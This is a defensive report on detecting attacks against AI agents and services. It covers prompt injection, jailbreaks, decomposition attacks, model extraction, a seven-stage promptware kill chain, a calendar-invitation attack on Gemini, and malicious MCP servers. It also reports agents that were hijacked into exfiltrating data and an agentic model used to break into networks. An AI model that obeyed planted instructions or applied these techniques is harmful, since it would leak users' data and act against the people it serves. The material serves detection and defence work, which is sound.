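# Detecting attacks on AI systems while they happen: monitoring gaps and multi-step attacks

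## Who defends an AI system, and against what

Attack detection for AI systems means noticing an attack on such a system early enough to stop it. Defenders record what the system does, run programs that search the records for signs of trouble, and investigate the alarms. Attacks are hard to detect when they consist of many small steps that the system's rules permit. A tool that judges one step at a time can let every step through, even though together they amount to a theft.

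Security people call the defenders the blue team, a name that comes from exercises. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a blue team in its glossary as a group that defends an organisation's information systems against mock attackers, the red team, while a neutral white team referees. The definition also covers real attacks, and in everyday use a blue team is whoever watches for, investigates and stops attacks on a system. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes these people as the staff of security operations centres and the engineers who keep services running. When an attack arrives as ordinary sentences, they cannot use some of their usual responses, such as disconnecting an infected laptop or blocking a hostile network address. The coalition tells them instead to slow down access to the affected model,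 put emergency filters on its output, and save the prompts and responses for the investigation.

### An assistant that reads and sends email

An office gives its staff an assistant that can read their email and send replies. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in response. Alone, the model can draft a reply but cannot open a mailbox, so the office runs it as an agent, which is a language model in a loop with tools that let it act. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as opening or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads at the next step. An employee who types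 "answer anything urgent" may set off a dozen tool calls. A session is one such run from start to finish, or one continuous conversation.

The loop puts the employee's request, the office's standing instructions and the body of a stranger's email into the same stretch of text, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it. Many agents also keep a memory between tasks, and some start other agents to do parts of the job. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six national cyber agencies wrote together, treats each of these components as another way for attackers to get in.

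Connecting an agent to a mailbox, a calendar and a customer database once required separate software for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaces these with a single format. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* distinguishes servers, which expose data or tools, from clients, the AI applications that connect to them. In the office, the model produces a structured request to send a message, the client translates the request into MCP, the server matches it to the right tool, and the tool sends the mail and returns a result. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the same sequence for a travel assistant.

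In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, the short message between client and server contains the method (a call to a tool), the name of the tool, the arguments (such as search terms) and the name of the calling application. The same version removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is separate and an application that wants to keep track of a run has to do so itself. Two months earlier, the NSA had objected that the protocol let implementers decide whether to tie a session to anyone's identity. A defender who looks only at MCP traffic may therefore see that something sent an email but be unable to tell which conversation led to it or who started that conversation.

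### The provider's view and the deployer's view

Blue teams at both the provider and the deployer monitor AI systems. The provider is the company that serves a model to many customers. Every request passes through its computers, so it can read what customers send and what the model returns, and compare one customer with another. The deployer is the organisation that builds the model into its own product or work, like the office with its email assistant. It can see its own mailboxes, files, logins and network connections, and it knows what its staff normally do.

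On the provider's side, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a routine of detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, identifying who is behind it where the evidence allows, banning the accounts and strengthening the safeguards. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. They matched 13,873 observations to a public catalogue of attack techniques, and a model graded each operator's skill from the prompts and the use of tools. No single victim could have collected data this broad. But the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to classify, so it doesn't show how much the company missed.

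A provider can miss an attack even when the text passes through its own machines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps and reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, because the deception and the money were outside the conversation, in an app that advertised its matches as human. The provider also can't always tell who is using an account. A political hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes by which a program identifies its account, and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with that of the rightful owners. Another account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers behind it. An attacker can also divide the work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports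 that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation, so that each provider sees only part of it.

The deployer has different blind spots. If the same malicious email reaches forty companies, each of them sees only one odd message. A deployer's knowledge of its own machines does not always help either, because an agent acts under an account that the organisation trusts. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a purchasing agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent had permission to do all of this.

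An intrusion in July 2026 shows that the company under attack can lack information that a model provider has. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events from its own systems, enough to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials that the intruder had touched, but it could not tell which model was driving the attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

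When several companies each see only part of an AI system, responsibility for defending it is also split. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) gives the example of an injection attack on a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data from a connected database. The coalition says the response often stalls because nobody has clear authority over detection and containment across the companies involved. It proposes assigning each layer an owner. The model provider would be responsible for the model's known weaknesses, the application's developer for its guardrails and input checks, and the deploying organisation for the policy on which data the chatbot could reach. This should shorten the arguments after an incident, but it does less for detection, because owning one layer does not give a company access to the records of the others.

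### The user who misuses the model and the outsider who plants instructions

Either a malicious user or an outsider can attack the office assistant. A malicious user has an account and types requests. An outsider needs no account and can attack by writing an email that the assistant will read. The user is then usually a victim, and may have asked only for a summary of the morning's email. Evidence of a malicious user's attack is in that user's own messages, while evidence of an outsider's attack is in the results that tools return. A detector built to look for bad intentions in what users type can therefore miss the outsider's attack entirely.

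The outsider uses prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model reads so that it acts for the attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. This works because the model reads both the stranger's words and the employee's in the shared stretch of text described above, and it can follow a stranger's sentence as if the employee had written it.

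A jailbreak is a way of wording or framing a request so that a model does something its safety training would normally make it refuse. Jailbreaks mostly come from users, though planted text can contain them too. A malicious user doesn't always need one. In another of the directorate's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write to those files, so it does both, erasing logs that an investigator would want.

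A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable. Pramod and colleagues define it as a series of requests from a user that together are enough to accomplish a harmful goal, though no single request is enough by itself. Under this definition, a filter that inspects one request at a time cannot detect the attack, however good the filter is, unless the wording of a request reveals the goal.

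In model extraction, an attacker sends a model a great many queries and uses the answers to train a copy of its abilities. The largest such campaign Anthropic has measured involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes it to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. A single exchange may be an unremarkable coding question, and a deployer would have no way to notice the campaign.

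### AI as the target and AI as the attacker

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes attacks on AI systems from attacks that only use AI as a tool. This report covers the first group, in which the target is an AI system or the company that runs it. The group includes misuse by paying customers, because they must defeat the provider's safeguards to get a model to do forbidden work, even if the eventual victim is someone else. What the attacker then does inside the victim's systems, such as a ministry's mail server, is a matter of conventional computer security.

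The two groups overlap in practice, since someone attacking an AI system may well be using one. A criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 injected instructions into an AI vendor's automated test environment, which then disclosed the credentials it held, including keys to several providers' models. The attacker switched to those keys to continue the intrusion. A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

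Automation on this scale changes what a defender can infer from an attacker's behaviour. Guru and colleagues examined a spying campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude ran as an agent with hacking tools attached through MCP. Claude scanned networks, broke into a server, collected credentials and moved on to other machines without waiting for an operator's input, though a human directed the final download of the data. They gave the campaign the highest possible score on their risk scale, yet it used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated medium-risk. The campaign differed from those accounts in how it chained one step to the next, which a count of techniques does not measure.

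### Before, during or after the harm

The usefulness of a detector's alarm depends heavily on whether it comes before an agent has done anything wrong, in time to prevent harm, or after the harm is done. Pramod and colleagues illustrate this with a test case. At message 14, an agent drafts an email to trick people out of their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending the email. It then gathers the passwords that come back, logs in with them, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong yet. An alarm at message 25 falls in what they call the harm window and leaves time to prevent the theft. By message 71 nobody can recall the stolen data, but an alarm still lets the blue team cancel the passwords, warn the victims and find out how the attacker got in.

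Defenders may have little time to respond. Anthropic describes an intrusion that went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The attacker who broke into Hugging Face moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

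False alarms limit how early and how often a detector can usefully raise an alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Most detectors score each session or message and raise an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Pramod and colleagues therefore cap the false-positive rate at 10 percent and compare how many attacks different monitors catch under that limit.

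That ceiling works for comparing monitors, but it would be far too loose for a deployer with heavy traffic, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a deployer handles 10,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. The detector flags 9 of the attacks and 999 of the 9,990 harmless sessions, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. With the same detection rate and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would raise about 10 false alarms a day and 9 real ones, few enough for a small team to read them all.

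## The stages of a multi-step attack

A kill chain is the ordered series of stages between an attacker's first access and the final harm. The term comes from the US military. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews could fire their mobile Scud missiles before American pilots found them. According to The CyberWire, a security news outlet, General John Jumper responded after the war by formalising the steps from finding a target to destroying it, which he wanted completed in less than ten minutes. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and a failure at any step interrupts the rest.

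Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to computer intrusions, where the defender tries to break the chain. Their version, written at the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven phases. The intruder researches the target (reconnaissance), packs malicious code into a file such as a PDF (weaponization) and sends it (delivery). The code runs (exploitation) and installs a back door (installation), which connects to the intruder's server (command and control). Only then can the intruder steal or damage anything (actions on objectives). They argue that "just one mitigation" stops the attack, because the intruder must complete every phase.

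That promise covers a single attempt, and a determined intruder makes several. In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, defenders block a delivery in December and discover a previously unknown exploit in the process. In March the intruders return with the same exploit but use new packaging and a new delivery route. These changes get past the defences that worked in December, so the defenders depend on a mitigation at another phase. By June the defenders have mitigations at every phase from weaponization to command and control.

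The chain also helps investigators work backwards. If they detect an intrusion at one stage, they can assume that the earlier stages succeeded and look for traces of them. Both the promise and this backward reasoning assume that every attack needs every stage.

### Seven stages of an attack through prompts

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar chain for applications built on language models. Promptware is the paper's term for text, images or audio that work like malware by exploiting the application's model. The paper proposes countermeasures for most stages. It gives less detail on what a defender would observe, though much of that follows from how each stage works.

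The attack begins with initial access, when the attacker's instructions enter the context, the text that the model reads. The main trace is the planted text, in an email, a web page or a tool's result, because no program changes and no account is added. A person looking at the screen may not see this text. Attackers have used characters that models read but applications don't display, and text in the same colour as its background.

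Brodt and colleagues propose filters that inspect incoming text, but these filters need constant updating as attacks change. Another option is for the agent to commit to a plan based on the user's request before it reads any outside content. Planted text then can't add a new tool to the plan, although it can still alter what goes into a tool call, such as the wording of a message. Using one model for the user's instructions and another for untrusted content provides stronger separation, but makes the system much less flexible.

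Privilege escalation here means a jailbreak, which makes the model more willing to use abilities it already has. Conventional privilege escalation gives the attacker a more powerful account, but a jailbreak leaves the account unchanged, so an access log would show the same permissions as before. A defender who has the text might notice wording that gives the model a new role or tells it to disregard its rules, followed by an action it would usually refuse. Countermeasures include training the model on hostile prompts, rewording or marking the input, and requiring several models to agree before an action goes ahead. These make a jailbreak less likely but do not rule it out.

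Reconnaissance comes next, after entry, whereas Hutchins and colleagues' chain puts it first. A conventional intruder studies the target from outside to find a way in. But someone who plants instructions on a web page may not know which application will read them or what that application can do. The instructions can therefore tell the model to check which files it can open, which other agents it can call, and whether it has a memory it can write to. In the logs, this might appear as an agent listing its tools or files when the user's request gave it no reason to.

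Many attackers skip this stage because they wrote their text for one known product. They have still done reconnaissance in the older sense, on their own copy of the product, where the defender can't watch. Brodt and colleagues found no countermeasure aimed at reconnaissance, but *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a short essay with the same title by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), includes constraining reconnaissance in its advice to defenders.

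Persistence means that the malicious instructions survive beyond a single response. In the weaker form, they stay in a stored email, document or calendar entry and have no effect until the application retrieves that item again. In the stronger form, they enter the assistant's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later conversation. A defender can look for a stored item that repeatedly enters the context, or for a memory entry that the user never asked for, but explaining such an entry requires finding the input that caused it. Proposed defences include asking the user before the assistant writes to memory, filtering stored documents, and wiping the memory regularly.

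Command and control lets the attacker change the instructions later. In a 2024 demonstration, a web page planted an entry in ChatGPT's memory that made ChatGPT check pages on the code-sharing site GitHub for new orders. A defender might notice repeated visits to one address unrelated to what the user wants, but blocking suspicious addresses wouldn't help much with a site as widely used as GitHub. Defenders can also apply filters on incoming text to the fetched orders. Several attackers in the published cases used planted text only to get code running on a machine, then installed an ordinary remote-control program. After that, the attack no longer passes through the model, so a monitor that reads prompts can't follow it.

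Lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, applications or users. In the 2024 Morris II demonstration, email assistants copied malicious instructions into the messages they drafted, which infected the recipients' assistants. Software can check for one sign of this, an outgoing message that closely resembles an incoming one. Within a single device, the sign may be an agent or app starting up during a task that doesn't involve it. Brodt and colleagues suggest giving an agent only the tools its current step requires, and placing a separate component between the model and sensitive data.

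Actions on objective are the harm itself, such as stolen data, a fraudulent payment or a command run on the victim's computer. This stage usually leaves the clearest trace, because the agent has to send or change something, but the destination may look legitimate. In an attack on the business software Agentforce, researchers sent customer data to an internet domain on the product's approved list. The domain's registration had expired, and they had bought it for $5.

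The defences at this last stage include checking each proposed action against the user's intent, asking the user to confirm it, and running the agent in a sealed environment. Canary tokens, which are unique strings placed among sensitive data, set off an alarm when they turn up somewhere they shouldn't, but by then the agent has already read the data.

### The calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini-based assistants by sending a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions. They needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. In one of their fourteen scenarios, the assistant streamed live video of the user to the attacker over Zoom.

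The user first asked the assistant about upcoming meetings. A calendar agent fetched the events and passed their titles, including the title of the attacker's invitation, to the central model that coordinates the other agents. This gave the attacker initial access. The invitation's title gave the assistant a new role, opening links, which Brodt and colleagues count as privilege escalation. It also made the assistant wait, so nothing unusual happened until the user said something like "thanks" and the assistant opened Zoom on the phone. They count the jump from assistant to Zoom as lateral movement and the video stream as the action on objective. They also count persistence, because the invitation stayed in the calendar and could take effect again at the next query. The attack covers five of the seven stages, all but reconnaissance and command and control.

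The delay let the attack bypass two of Google's safeguards. Only the central model could start another agent, and each agent shared only its output, not its working text. But the title was part of the calendar agent's output, so it reached the central model and was still in the context when the user next spoke.

Because of the delay, a defender sees the cause and the effect in different turns. In the turn when the invitation entered the context, the assistant only read a calendar, as the user had asked. In the later turn, after the user said a polite word, the assistant launched an app it had permission to launch. The evidence of an attack is the connection between the two turns and the fact that the user never mentioned a video call.

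Nassi and colleagues suggest testing for this kind of connection. The system works out what the assistant would do with and without the outside data, and asks the user to confirm whenever the results differ. Without the invitation, "thanks" would not open Zoom, so the system would ask before opening it. Their other proposals include a countdown with a cancel button before the assistant acts, and a rule against starting new agents after the assistant has read outside data.

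Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google later said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for prompt injection. The researchers estimate that a full set of defences would lower the risk of the video attack from critical to medium. They based this on scores for the skill, equipment and time an attacker would then need, and did not rerun the attacks against the improved system. They used their own accounts in all the experiments, so the work shows that the attacks were possible but doesn't identify any real victims.

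### Thirty-six studies and incidents

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 published cases, dated from February 2023 to January 2026, by the stages each reached. Their abstract puts the number of cases with four or more stages at no fewer than 21, but their introduction puts it at no fewer than 15. Counting the rows of their table gives 22, of which seven date from 2024 and 15 from 2025 or January 2026. The introduction's figure matches the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

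| Stage | 2023 (3 cases) | 2024 (12) | 2025 to January 2026 (21) | All (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Cases with four or more stages | 0 | 7 | 15 | 22 |

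No case has more than five stages. The count of 22 cases with four or more stages also depends on a generous definition of persistence. In nine of the 17 cases with persistence, the instructions only remained in a stored email, document or similar item that the application might retrieve again. Nassi and colleagues described their own calendar attack as short-term poisoning of a single session, separate from attacks on long-term memory. If those nine cases did not count as persistent, the count of 22 would fall to 17.

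The cases can't show how common long attacks are. Brodt and colleagues call them prominent and popular, but describe no search method or selection rule. Many are demonstrations by security researchers, who have good reason to publish an attack that goes further than the last one. An attack that a filter blocked at the first stage would probably never have become a published case. The 61 percent figure for attacks with four or more stages therefore applies only to these cases, not to attacks on AI systems in general. The rise since 2023 is also hard to interpret. It may reflect more capable attackers, but over the same period assistants also gained memories and tools, and persistence and lateral movement are hard to achieve without them. The review does establish that attacks of four and five stages have worked against widely used products.

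### MITRE ATLAS

Defenders who want to compare attacks also need common names for what attackers do. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Release 2026.07 groups techniques under sixteen tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection (MITRE, 2026). Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional intrusions. The other two are specific to AI: getting access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on.

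ATLAS avoids the confusion over reconnaissance by having two tactics. Reconnaissance is gathering information to plan an attack, and discovery is learning about the system after getting in. Brodt and colleagues use "reconnaissance" for something closer to discovery. The two schemes also classify prompt injection differently. ATLAS puts it under execution, the stage where the attacker's instructions are run, while Brodt and colleagues treat it as initial access. ATLAS lists jailbreaks under both privilege escalation and defence evasion. Two blue teams could record the same malicious email under different stages, so a shared report should describe what happened as well as name the stage.

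MITRE marks each case study in its catalogue as an incident or an exercise, which separates real attacks from demonstrations. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a field that rates the evidence for each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research setting. A small team could use these labels to prioritize techniques that attackers have already used. But the labels don't measure how often a technique occurs, and a new technique may have a low rating only because nobody has detected its use.

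ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025, not counting their subdivisions. *MITRE ATLAS*, by the training company CyberDefenders, counts about 101 as of the May 2026 release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and expanded its coverage of agents. ATT&CK also added AI-focused techniques in October, in version 20, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A team that says it covers a certain share of ATLAS should say which release it means, because the same defences will cover a smaller share as the list grows.

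### Attacks that do not follow the order

Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once, and they offer the chain as an aid to thinking. A six-stage variant covers agents connected through MCP. Allowing for skipped and merged stages makes the model fit more attacks, but it weakens the earlier claim that breaking one stage is enough, because blocking a stage only stops attacks that depend on it. Judging by the 36 cases, a perfect defence against command and control would have affected two attacks, and a perfect defence against lateral movement would have affected eleven. Some of those attackers could still have reached a smaller goal without the blocked stage.

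Only initial access and the final action appear in every case. Schneier and colleagues consider prompt injection impossible to fix in current language models and advise defenders to assume that attackers will get in. Limits on what an agent may do are therefore especially valuable, because they apply however the attacker got in. But these limits also make agents less useful. A sealed environment, for example, removes some of the abilities people use agents for.

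Expecting a fixed order can also lead to bad alarm rules. If a monitor treats a change to the assistant's memory as serious only after detecting a jailbreak, it will miss an attacker who asks for nothing the model would refuse. A rule that requires four stages before raising an alarm would have missed 14 of the 36 published attacks. A paying customer carrying out a decomposition attack may not trigger either rule, because they already have legitimate access and may not need a jailbreak.

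When an attack merges stages, defenders have less time to respond. The new role, the waiting condition and the order to open Zoom all arrived at once in the title of the calendar invitation. In the Morris II demonstration, the same email carried both the stolen data and the infection to the next person. A defender who catches that email before it leaves can stop both the theft and the spread, but one who expects the theft to come after the spread may think there is still time to prevent it.

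Investigators can also go wrong when they reason backward from a late-phase alarm. Hutchins and colleagues could infer from such an alarm that the earlier phases had succeeded, because their intruders had to install something before they could steal anything. An AI agent that sends out private files may have no lasting infection, or it may be acting on a memory entry from a conversation weeks earlier, in which case the current session contains the theft but not the entry point. Investigators have to check for both, because closing the session ends the attack only if there is no lasting infection.

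Some attacks run the stages in a different order. MITRE's catalogue includes an exercise against OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own devices. A web page caused the assistant to run a script, which added instructions that the assistant would read in future sessions. Those instructions let the attacker send new commands. Brodt and colleagues place running code on the victim's machine in their last stage, but here it came before persistence and command and control. Defenders who assumed the script was the end of the attack would have started cleaning up while the attacker still had control.

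Other attacks on AI systems involve no malicious prompt. In an incident from September 2025, someone published a free MCP server under the name of the email service Postmark. It worked as promised until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. Then an update added the attacker's address as a hidden recipient of every email it sent. The agents using the server did what their users asked, so a defender watching for injections or jailbreaks would have seen neither. A record of each outgoing email's recipients would have revealed the extra address.

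When MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, it matched them to the techniques in ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that the attackers rely on, rather than for a sequence. A defence at a chokepoint works whatever order the other steps come in, as long as the attackers can't replace the technique it blocks.

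## What defenders record and what they cannot see

Telemetry is the set of records a system produces about its own activity. An agent can produce a lot of it, from the employee's first message to the network connection that carries data out of the company. What defenders choose to keep limits which attacks they can notice, because a detector can't work on an event that left no record. For example, a log of each outgoing email's recipients would have exposed the fake Postmark server.

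### One request and the records it can leave

Suppose an employee tells the office assistant to answer a supplier's email about the March invoice. An attacker controls the supplier's mailbox, and the email contains hidden text telling the assistant to attach the payroll file.

As the assistant works through this request, a defender can keep a record at ten points.

| Point in the request | Record a defender can keep |
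|---|---|
| User message | The text, the time, the account and the session |
| System instructions | The version of the office's standing instructions that the model had at that moment |
| Retrieved documents | The supplier's email exactly as the model received it, with its sender |
| Tool definitions | The description of each tool on offer, with a fingerprint that changes whenever the wording does |
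| Tool calls and results | The tool, what the agent asked it to do, and what came back |
| Memory writes | The new entry and the input that came just before it |
| Messages between agents | The sender, the recipient and the text |
| Operating-system events | The programs that started and the files they opened |
| Network traffic | The destination, the time and the amount of data, though encryption usually hides the content |
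| Credentials used | Which key or account opened which service |

Defenders have to record the email as the model received it. A copy cleaned up for display may lose the hidden text, which is the best evidence of the attack.

Different programs write these records. The assistant's own software logs the conversation, the operating system logs program and file activity (which older kinds of detector already monitor), and the mail service logs which key opened the mailbox. If the records share an identifier, such as a session number, an investigator can combine them in minutes. Otherwise, the investigator has to match them by time, which is hard when the assistant is working for a hundred people at once.

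### A log entry for one tool call

The most useful record is probably the one for a tool call, because a tool call turns the agent's text into an action. In the payroll example, the entry for the outgoing email might contain these fields.

| Field | Value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November, 09:14:07 | Had the agent already read the supplier's email? |
| Session | 4471 | Which other steps belong to the same run? |
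| User | j.ortiz | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| User's request | "Answer the supplier about the March invoice" | Did anyone ask for this? |
| Agent | Mail assistant, instructions version 12 | Which agent acted, and under what standing orders? |
| Server and tool | Mail server, send message | What kind of action was it? |
| Definition fingerprint | 9f3c, as at approval | Has the tool's description changed since someone approved it? |
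| Arguments | To the supplier, with payroll.xlsx | What left, and where did it go? |
| Source of data | Step 6, read file | Which earlier step supplied the attachment? |
| Latest outside input | Email 8812 | Which stranger's text could have influenced the agent? |
| Credential | Mailbox key 3 | Which access should the blue team cancel? |
| Approval | Not required | Did a person see this before it happened? |
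| Result | Sent, 240 KB | Did it work? |

An MCP message supplies only a few of these fields, such as the tool's name and the arguments. The deployer's software has to add the user, the request, the session and the origin of the data. The entry records an identifying number for the mailbox key, not the key itself, so that anyone who steals the log doesn't also get the key.

A detector needs these facts in a form it can compare. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a program that would sit between the MCP client and its servers and turn every call into 20 numbers. Five record whether the call reads, writes, executes, uses the network or changes a configuration. One scores how sensitive the arguments are. Four describe the flow of data, such as whether a call passes on the output of an earlier one or crosses from one server to another. Three cover timing, and the other seven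 indicate possible trouble in what the tool returns, such as text that reads like an order, an unusual volume of data or a changed tool definition.

Narayan and colleagues have designed ChainWatch but have not yet built or tested it. Because it would sit between client and server, it would record the payroll file being read and then sent, but not the employee's request, which stays inside the application. It would therefore have to judge the email without knowing that the employee had asked only about an invoice. It would also miss anything the agent does without MCP, such as running a command through a tool built into the application.

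### Events that leave no record

Gaps in telemetry have different causes, and more logging fixes only some of them. Some events leave no record. Others leave a record that looks the same whether the agent was under attack or doing its job. In other cases, several organisations each hold part of the evidence, and nobody combines it.

Narayan and colleagues report that the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to keep an audit log of tool calls, so an attack made of many calls may leave no trace at the protocol level. They also report that a server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it, and that the client has no built-in way to detect the change. Their review covers work published up to April 2026, before the specification's July release, so the wording they relied on may have changed.

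A deployer can fill both gaps, since nothing in the specification, as Narayan and colleagues describe it, prevents logging. But logging only tool names would not be enough. In an attack they take from earlier research, a WhatsApp server offers a tool that returns harmless facts. The tool's definition changes after approval, and the next time the agent uses the tool, the agent redirects the victim's private messages. The log would contain the same tool name before and after the change, so only a stored copy or fingerprint of the definition would show the difference.

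Intruders who control a machine can also watch the data passing through it, often without creating the log entries that a download would leave. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attacker who exploited a flaw in the software that runs the company's models. The company established that the attacker had downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data from 18 agents, but it could say only that the attacker might have observed the requests its server was handling on 8 November.

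Employees create another gap when they use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. If someone pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account, the employer has no record of the prompt, the answer or any tool calls. Its network log may contain a connection to the chatbot's address, but not what the employee sent. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, Taiwan's Executive Yuan bars its staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information, and Hong Kong tells officials not to enter classified or personal data into public AI platforms. Such rules may well prevent some leaks, but they leave no record when an employee ignores them.

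A provider has no records of a model that runs on someone else's hardware. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp let people run openly published models on their own computers, and the cheapest complete machine that the security company Dragos lists for this purpose costs $6,950. A careful deployer may get better records this way, because it controls every point in the table above. But an attacker who uses a model on a private machine to plan an intrusion never appears in a provider's logs, so the target has to rely on its own logs. Finding Ollama on an employee's laptop doesn't show whether the prompts stayed there, because the program also has a cloud mode.

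### Records that fit both an attack and ordinary work

A defender with complete logs may still be unable to tell whether an agent's action was legitimate. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have caused it, and the log entry is the same either way. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks a coding agent to summarise GitHub issues. One issue contains instructions that lead the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The logs look as legitimate as those of the purchasing agent that an attacker used to approve payments.

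Li and colleagues set out six questions that an audit of an agent should answer:

- Where did the risk enter?
- How did it develop during the run?
- Did it persist?
- Did it spread to other agents?
- Why did the agent take the dangerous action?
- What harm followed?

They judge that ordinary logging helps partly with entry, persistence and harm, and gives no direct help with the other three. Tracing, which records how one call led to the next, helps partly with all six. These ratings are not measurements, and the only method that gets full marks is the one they propose. But the low mark for "why" is hard to dispute. In the payroll example, the time, tool and recipient all fit honest work, so the investigator needs the user's request and the supplier's email to see that something went wrong.

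Defenders can easily misread a record. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, disclosed in November 2026 that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some of the requests forwarded to it and automatically opened some of them. The owner of a private website at one of those addresses would have seen an unexpected visit in the site's log, and a thief who had read the prompt could have left the same entry.

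### Records that different companies hold

A customer's request to a model may pass through several companies. An aggregator such as OpenRouter accepts requests in one format and forwards them to inference providers, the companies that run the models on their own machines. Some providers forward the requests again. Every company along the way can read the whole prompt, but the customer's log records only the request to the first company.

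Suppose a prompt contains a working key to the customer's cloud account, and an intruder at the third company copies it. The cloud service records a login with a valid key, and the inference provider may have a record of the request that contained the key. Neither has a reason to contact the other. The customer could connect the two records but may not know that the third company exists. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July, when it could not tell from its own records whose model was attacking.

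### Canary tokens

A canary token can be a string of text hidden among sensitive data, a web link that reports every visit, or a key that works but opens an empty account. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the link or the key, so any use suggests that someone has found what they shouldn't have. The office could put a note with such a key in its email archive. The assistant might read the note without triggering an alarm, but the blue team gets one if someone tries the key. Because the key exists in only one place, the team also learns where the thief got it.

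This works across company boundaries because the token stays the same wherever it goes. It also doesn't depend on recognising the steps of an attack, which makes it attractive when every step looks normal. But a thief who reads the token without using it sets off no alarm. An opened link is also weaker evidence than a used key. Software opens links for innocent reasons, as MiniMax's monitoring apparently did, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for logging in with a stranger's key.

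### The Dragos study

Dragos made the largest public use of canary tokens on AI services. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the company put the tokens in two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts, and companies that kept data despite customers' instructions not to. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer defences.

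The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that each prompt carried unique web links and unique keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys were real, but the accounts behind them were empty and logged everything. When someone used a key, Dragos could look up which prompt had contained it, which model and router had received that prompt, and which privacy setting applied.

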